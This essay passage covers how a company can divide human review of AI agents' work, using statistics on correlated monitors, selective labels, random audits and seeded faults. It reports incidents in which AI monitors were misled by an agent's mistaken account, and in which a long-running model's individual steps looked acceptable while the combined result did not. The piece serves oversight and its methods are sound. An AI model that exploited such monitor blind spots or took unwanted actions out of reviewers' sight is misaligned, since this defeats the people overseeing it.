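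Full coverage makes random sampling less important for faults that the monitor can recognise. It doesn't help with faults that the monitor always misses, and buying more monitors may not help much either. If n monitors have an average correlation of ρ between their mistakes, they are worth about this many independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a test in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.44 between the nine. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand monitors would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. The judges in that test were rating text, and monitors that read agents' actions may be more correlated or less. Even so, a reconciliation script or a person is likely to add more than a tenth AI monitor.

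#### Missing context

*Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors shown only a model's actions did moderately well, and that monitors also shown its written reasoning did better. This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's explanations from the auto-mode classifier, because the two tests measured different things and reasoning can mislead a monitor as well as inform it. When Anthropic tried its existing monitors on three of the four internet incidents, one monitor would probably have missed an incident because it accepted the model's mistaken account of its situation. The auto-mode classifier would have caught that incident but mostly failed to block another. Using monitors that see the agent's reasoning alongside monitors that don't would cover more than using either kind alone.

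A monitor can also lack context because it looks at one action at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work for hours or days, whose individual steps could look acceptable even when the combined result was not. OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can stop it and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier problem cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the remaining misses minor.

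In an office, the relevant steps may be weeks apart or taken by different agents. Even a monitor that reads one whole run can't detect that the agent is using a permission meant for a clean-up in March. The monitor needs a list of standing permissions with the reason for each, and somebody has to keep that list accurate.

#### The time that alerts take

Reviewing alerts takes the same human time that the company is trying to divide. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic's filters select about 50 cases a week from the internal activity its monitors read and pass them to researchers for manual review. In spring 2026, Anthropic's automated reviews flagged faulty training environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models, faster than people could deal with them. Reviewers also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use for longer.

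If each of the invented company's 8,000 routine tasks involves ten screened actions, auto mode's 0.4% false-alarm rate would produce 320 false alarms a week. Checking them at two minutes each would take 640 of the company's 6,000 review minutes. Spending those minutes on judgment-heavy work instead would prevent about 21 units of harm. Faults in ordinary routine tasks cause about 79 units of harm a week, so the alerts are worth reading if they prevent more than 27% of it. If reviewers recognise only 70% of the real faults among so many false alarms, the monitor has to flag at least 39% of the faults early enough for someone to prevent the damage. The quick stage alone would produce 6,800 false alarms, which would take more than twice the company's total review time to check.

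The company can reduce this load by letting the agent retry blocked actions that are easy to undo and reserving human review for alerts about payments, permissions and deletions. It still has to choose which alerts people read.

Reviewers also need to keep examining random unflagged tasks, because alerts can't reveal kinds of fault that every monitor misses. The earlier plan set aside 100 minutes a week for random checks of ordinary routine tasks, enough for about 100 tasks. If the company drew these from the unflagged tasks and found no faults in a year, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about five faulty tasks a week were getting past its automatic checks. This assumes that reviewers notice 90% of faults and that neither the agents nor the monitors have changed.

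## Test the division and change it

A company learns about its agents' faults mostly from the tasks it chose to review. If it uses those faults to decide what to review next, a wrong first guess about where the risks are can look right for years.

### How a division confirms itself

Suppose agents do equal numbers of record updates and file transfers, and 1% of each are faulty. Reviewers examine 90 record updates and ten transfers every week. If they notice every fault, in ten weeks they will find about nine faulty updates and one faulty transfer. A manager who compares those counts will conclude that record updates are nine times as dangerous and keep the same split of reviews. Dividing the faults by the number of reviews would give 1% for both. But if nobody reviewed transfers, there would be no rate to calculate, and transfers would seem faultless.

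Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* illustrates it with bail. A court finds out whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases them, so its records can't show whether the defendants it kept in jail would have returned.

The best-known studies of the resulting feedback are about policing. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use from a national health survey. Two areas with mostly poor and non-white residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city, although estimated drug use was fairly even across the city. Lum and Isaac then ran the police records through an algorithm from PredPol, a company that sells crime forecasts. Officers following its forecasts would mostly have gone back to the same areas. In a simulation that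 added 20% more recorded crimes wherever officers went, predicted crime in those areas rose even further above the rest of the city.

The study simulated what could have happened in Oakland. It also assumes that drug users commit drug crimes where they live, as Lum notes in HRDAG's summary of the study, *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016). Street dealing may be more concentrated than drug use, which would explain part of the difference in arrests.

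*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models such a loop with an officer who visits one of two areas each day, choosing at random in proportion to the crimes already on record in each. The paper proves that if a visit has a 10% chance of uncovering a crime in one area and 11% in the other, the officer eventually spends practically all their time in the area with 11%. If the chances are equal, the split of visits settles at a random level that depends on the starting records, and further patrols never reveal that the areas are alike.

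Residents' reports weaken the loop but don't remove it, even though they come in regardless of where the officer is. The remedy is to give each discovery less weight the more often officers visit the place. If the officer spends 90% of days in one area, the corrected model ignores 90% of the crimes found there and 10% of those found in the other. In simulations, the shares then settled close to the true ones. The correction assumes that officers notice the same proportion of crimes everywhere, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it may fail otherwise.

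An office can estimate fault rates more easily, because it can divide the faults it finds by the number of reviews. But it still has to review some tasks of every kind and know whether reviewers miss some kinds of fault more often than others.

### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) selects most audits because something about a tax return looks wrong. It also runs the National Research Program, which audits a random sample of returns almost line by line. The IRS uses the results to estimate how much tax people fail to pay and to update the models that select its other audits.

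Such programmes are hard to protect when money is short. According to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the sample fell from 45,000 returns for 2001 to about 4,000. For 2021, the IRS drew 1,500 of these from all taxpayers and chose the other 2,500 mainly because their predicted error was high. The number of sampled returns claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a credit for low-paid workers, fell from more than 2,500 to fewer than 500. The IRS also dropped its old sampling method before it had the audit results needed to compare it with the new one.

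Old samples can also mislead. In *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, Johnson notes that the tax gap projection for 2022 still relies on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016, and that the update due in autumn 2025 is late. Old audits are still of some use because tax habits change slowly, but an agent can behave differently the day after its model is changed.

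Random audits look wasteful because many of them find nothing. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) tested whether one set of audits could both recover money and estimate the average underpayment across all taxpayers. Using past random audits with known results, they had different rules each choose 600 returns a year for nine years and produce that estimate.

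| Rule for choosing returns | Unpaid tax found | Average error of the estimate | Spread between repeated runs | Audits that found under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| The same, with 10% chosen at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Riskier returns more likely, all odds known | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
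| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

The rule with known odds corrects for uneven selection as the remedy for policing does, by giving less weight to results from returns that were likely to be chosen. Its 0.4% error is an average over 20 runs, and a single run typically missed by about 31%. Choosing only the returns with the highest predictions gave steadier estimates, but they tended to be wrong in the same direction, so repeated runs wouldn't correct them. Choosing 10% at random removed more than half of that error. It also found 5% less tax, a difference small enough to be chance.

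A company that wants one reliable figure for each kind of task should probably keep a separate random sample, because it is simple and doesn't require trusting a model. The tax results suggest that a small sample costs little.

### When reviews crowd onto simple cases

Shifting reviews towards routine work can also go too far. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although the agency doesn't record race. An important part of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit.

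To explain the gap, the researchers needed to know what audits would have found in returns that the IRS had not selected. They took nearly 72,000 random audits and tested different selection rules on those that involved the credit. When they selected for the largest total underpayment, they chose Black claimants less often than other claimants. When they selected for wrongly claimed credits instead, they chose Black claimants more often, and the results resembled the IRS's actual choices.

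Errors in credits often concern whether a child qualifies, which is fairly simple to check. The largest underpayments came from hidden business income. An audit cost the IRS $369.70 on average if the claimant had substantial business income, and $23.09 otherwise. If the IRS looked for total underpayment, the share of audits involving claimants with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%.

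Elzayn and colleagues attribute the disparity to the choice of target rather than the low cost of simple audits. But the low cost may be one reason a poor target stays in place, since changing it would probably force the IRS to do fewer audits. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that the change would uncover additional underpayment worth much more than the additional cost. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) also found that the cheapest audits aren't necessarily the best value. An extra dollar spent on audits brought in more than $12 from taxpayers in the top tenth by income, and $5 from those in the bottom half.

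An office could make the same mistake by rewarding reviewers for the number of faults they find. A reviewer can check 30 calendar changes in the time it takes to read one memo, and may well find more faults, but few of them will matter. Counting harm prevented per minute avoids this if the estimates of harm are reasonable. The office can also copy the researchers' method and apply a proposed selection rule to its past random reviews to see which known faults the rule would have picked out. With only five or six known faults, though, the result will mostly reflect luck.

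### Measure what reviewers miss

#### A random floor

Under the compulsory monthly checks proposed earlier, reviewers check a minimum share of every kind of task, chosen at random. If they check 300 tasks this way and find no faults, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 1%, or below 2% if reviewers catch only half of the faults. If they find two faults, the best estimate before allowing for missed faults is 0.7%, with a 95% interval from about 0.1% to 2.4%.

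These figures are valid only if the tasks are selected at random. A reviewer who replaces a dull transfer with an odd-looking one will push the estimate up, and one who skips records that are hard to open may push it down. Software should therefore draw the tasks and list any that nobody finished reviewing. Faults that reviewers find by following a suspicion are useful, but they should be counted separately.

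A random floor also can't cover work that the agent hasn't done yet. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) uses the term "audit blind spots" for situations that an agent will often meet in its new role but that existing logs rarely contain. More logs of the old work won't help if these situations never occur in it. The paper's method adds a limited number of trials aimed at the gaps, which improved performance estimates in two simulated environments and on real driving data. The method is untested on office work, but the idea is easy to apply. Before the office agent takes over supplier payments, an administrator could give it 20 invented payments on a copy of the system, including one for a duplicate invoice and one to a closed bank account.

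#### Seeded failures

The company can measure how often reviewers notice faults by planting some, using the seeded failures mentioned earlier. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. After the screener decides, the machine shows whether they spotted the planted image. This gives the airport a catch rate and gives screeners practice with objects they would otherwise rarely see.

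Screeners who score well on planted images may still miss items that a person is trying to hide. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried banned items past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests covered the whole checkpoint, including body searches, so the results aren't directly comparable with scores on planted images.

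In 2026, Yin, Su and Li proposed paying people for catching errors planted in AI-assisted work, and Anthropic tests monitors with invented attacks. An office should plant faults at the start of its checking process, so that they pass through the same scripts and monitors as real work before a person sees them.

Planted faults must stay in copies, or someone's refund could go to the wrong account. Reviewers should also treat every fault as real until they have reported it, since they may otherwise dismiss a real one as a test.

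If reviewers catch 28 of 40 planted faults, the catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval from about 55% to 82%. If they then find two faults in 300 randomly chosen tasks, the estimated true fault rate is about 1% instead of 0.7%. The catch rate may fall if the company stops planting faults, because people are more likely to miss faults when they are rare.

The hardest problem is that invented faults may not resemble real ones. People tend to invent faults that are easy to imagine, which reviewers probably look for anyway. Real faults from past work, with the names and amounts changed, are a better source. The company should calculate a separate catch rate for each type of fault, because an overall average could hide the fact that reviewers might catch 90% of wrong dates but only 30% of excessive permissions.

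Comparing how often reviewers catch planted faults and real ones can show whether the planted faults are too easy to find. Suppose reviewers found six real faults during a quarter, and customers later reported six more in tasks the reviewers had passed. The reviewers caught at most half of the real faults in the work they examined, and less than half if some remain hidden. If they caught 90% of the planted faults that quarter, the planted faults were too easy.

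#### Two independent reviews

Two people can also review the same tasks without seeing each other's notes. Suppose an administrator finds 12 faults, an accountant finds 10, and six appear on both lists. Together they have found 16. The administrator found six of the accountant's ten faults, which suggests a catch rate of 60%. If 12 faults are 60% of the total, the total is 20, so both reviewers missed four:

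total faults ≈ 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by counting how many of the animals they marked on one visit turn up again on the next. With numbers this small, the true total could easily be anywhere from 16 to about 25.

The calculation assumes that a fault one reviewer misses is no harder than average for the other to find. In practice, both will tend to miss the subtle ones. Suppose there are 40 faults, and each reviewer notices half of the 20 obvious ones and a tenth of the 20 subtle ones. Each finds 12 on average, with about five in common, so the formula gives a total of about 28. Faults that neither reviewer can recognise have no effect on the estimate. Two copies of one AI model might produce identical lists of 12 faults, and the formula would then give a total of 12, as if they had missed nothing.

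The IRS has a similar problem, so it compares the results of different examiners to estimate what a hypothetical best examiner would have found in every audit. For 2014 to 2016, this adjustment raised the estimate of individuals' underreported tax from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. GAO points out that the higher figure still leaves out whatever every examiner misses, and that it could be too high if some examiners report errors that aren't there.

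In an IRS pilot, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers looked at the same returns as the usual examiners and generally picked out different issues. Using reviewers with different skills is a good way to find more faults, but it makes the formula prone to overestimating the total. If a lawyer and an administrator find 10 and 12 faults with only one in common, the formula estimates 120 faults, mainly because the two were looking for different things. The formula works best for one type of fault at a time. When the reviewers are similar, its estimate is better read as a minimum.

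### One quarter at the invented company

The invented company starts the quarter with its earlier plan for 6,000 minutes of review a week. Reviewers read 190 of the 200 judgment-heavy tasks and check all 100 access requests, which are the company's high-reach routine tasks. They also spend 100 minutes on 100 randomly chosen ordinary routine tasks, which the company divides into 40 calendar changes, 30 changes to contact details and 30 changes to bank details. The company also plants 20 faulty changes of each kind, and the figures below leave out the time these take.

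| Kind of task | Tasks a week | Reviews in 13 weeks | Real faults found | Harm prevented per minute | Planted faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment-heavy tasks | 200 | 2,470 | 25 | 0.034 | 10 of 20 |
| Access requests | 100 | 1,300 | 1 | 0.038 | 15 of 20 |
| Bank details | 300 | 390 | 4 | 0.103 | 14 of 20 |
| Contact details | 1,600 | 390 | 0 | 0 | 17 of 20 |
| Calendar changes | 6,000 | 520 | 1 | 0.019 | 18 of 20 |

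Harm per fault and review times are the same as before. The company needs the catch rate to estimate how many faults remain, but not to calculate harm prevented per minute, because the number of faults found already reflects the catch rate. Reviewers found faults in about 1% of bank-detail changes and caught 70% of the planted ones, so the true rate is probably near 1.5%. That is 15 times the rate the plan assumed, and means four or five wrong accounts a week.

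The company therefore gives bank details a higher rating and decides to check all 300 changes each week. This takes another 270 minutes, which must come from judgment-heavy work, so reviewers read 181 of those tasks instead of 190. The extra checks should prevent about 28 units of harm a week, while reading fewer judgment-heavy tasks should add about nine, for a net gain of roughly $19,000. But the worst expected loss from one deliberate act in judgment-heavy work rises from 52.5 to about 54.8 units. The company should choose the 19 unread tasks at random, because always skipping memos from the most trusted manager would create a new kind of work that nobody checks.

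Four faults are too few to estimate the fault rate precisely. The 95% interval for the share of bank-detail checks that find a fault runs from about 0.3% to 2.6%, and if the true share is below 0.34%, the extra time would be better spent on judgment-heavy tasks. The company therefore commits to the new division for only one quarter. If reviewers check all 3,900 bank-detail changes in that quarter and find fewer than about 13 faults, they can move the extra time back to the memos.

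That may well happen, because three of the four faults had the same cause. When a customer had sent two requests, the agent used the older one. An administrator corrects the instructions and searches the log for other cases. Fixing a cause is usually better than checking for its effects forever, but the company needs another quarter of reviews to know whether the fix worked.

The company keeps its 30 random checks of contact details a week instead of taking the extra minutes from them, even though contact details had the cleanest record. Reviewers found no faults in 390 reviews, but the rate at which they would find one could still be as high as 0.8% of tasks. At 0.8%, checking contact details would prevent more than twice as much harm per minute as reading memos.

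### Signs that the division is wrong

Some problems shouldn't wait for the quarterly revision. To notice them, the company should record for every fault when it happened, when someone discovered it and who discovered it. One missed fault proves little, since even a good division misses some, but these patterns are a reason to look again:

- **Outsiders report faults first.** If customers keep finding errors in work that the company rarely reviews, the reviews are probably in the wrong place. An easier complaint form can also increase such reports, so the company should check whether it has changed how people complain.
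- **Faults take a long time to come to light.** Average delays look too short at first, because the slowest discoveries haven't happened yet. After one quarter of records, no fault from that quarter can show a delay of more than 13 weeks, so the company should update the figures for old quarters as more faults emerge.
- **Random reviews find faults that targeted reviews and monitors never flag.** Even two or three with the same cause suggest a gap in the selection rule.
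- **A kind of task has no completed reviews.** Its clean record means nothing, whether people forgot it or kept putting it off.
- **The agents have changed but the division hasn't.** Last quarter's fault rates may no longer apply after a change of model or permissions.
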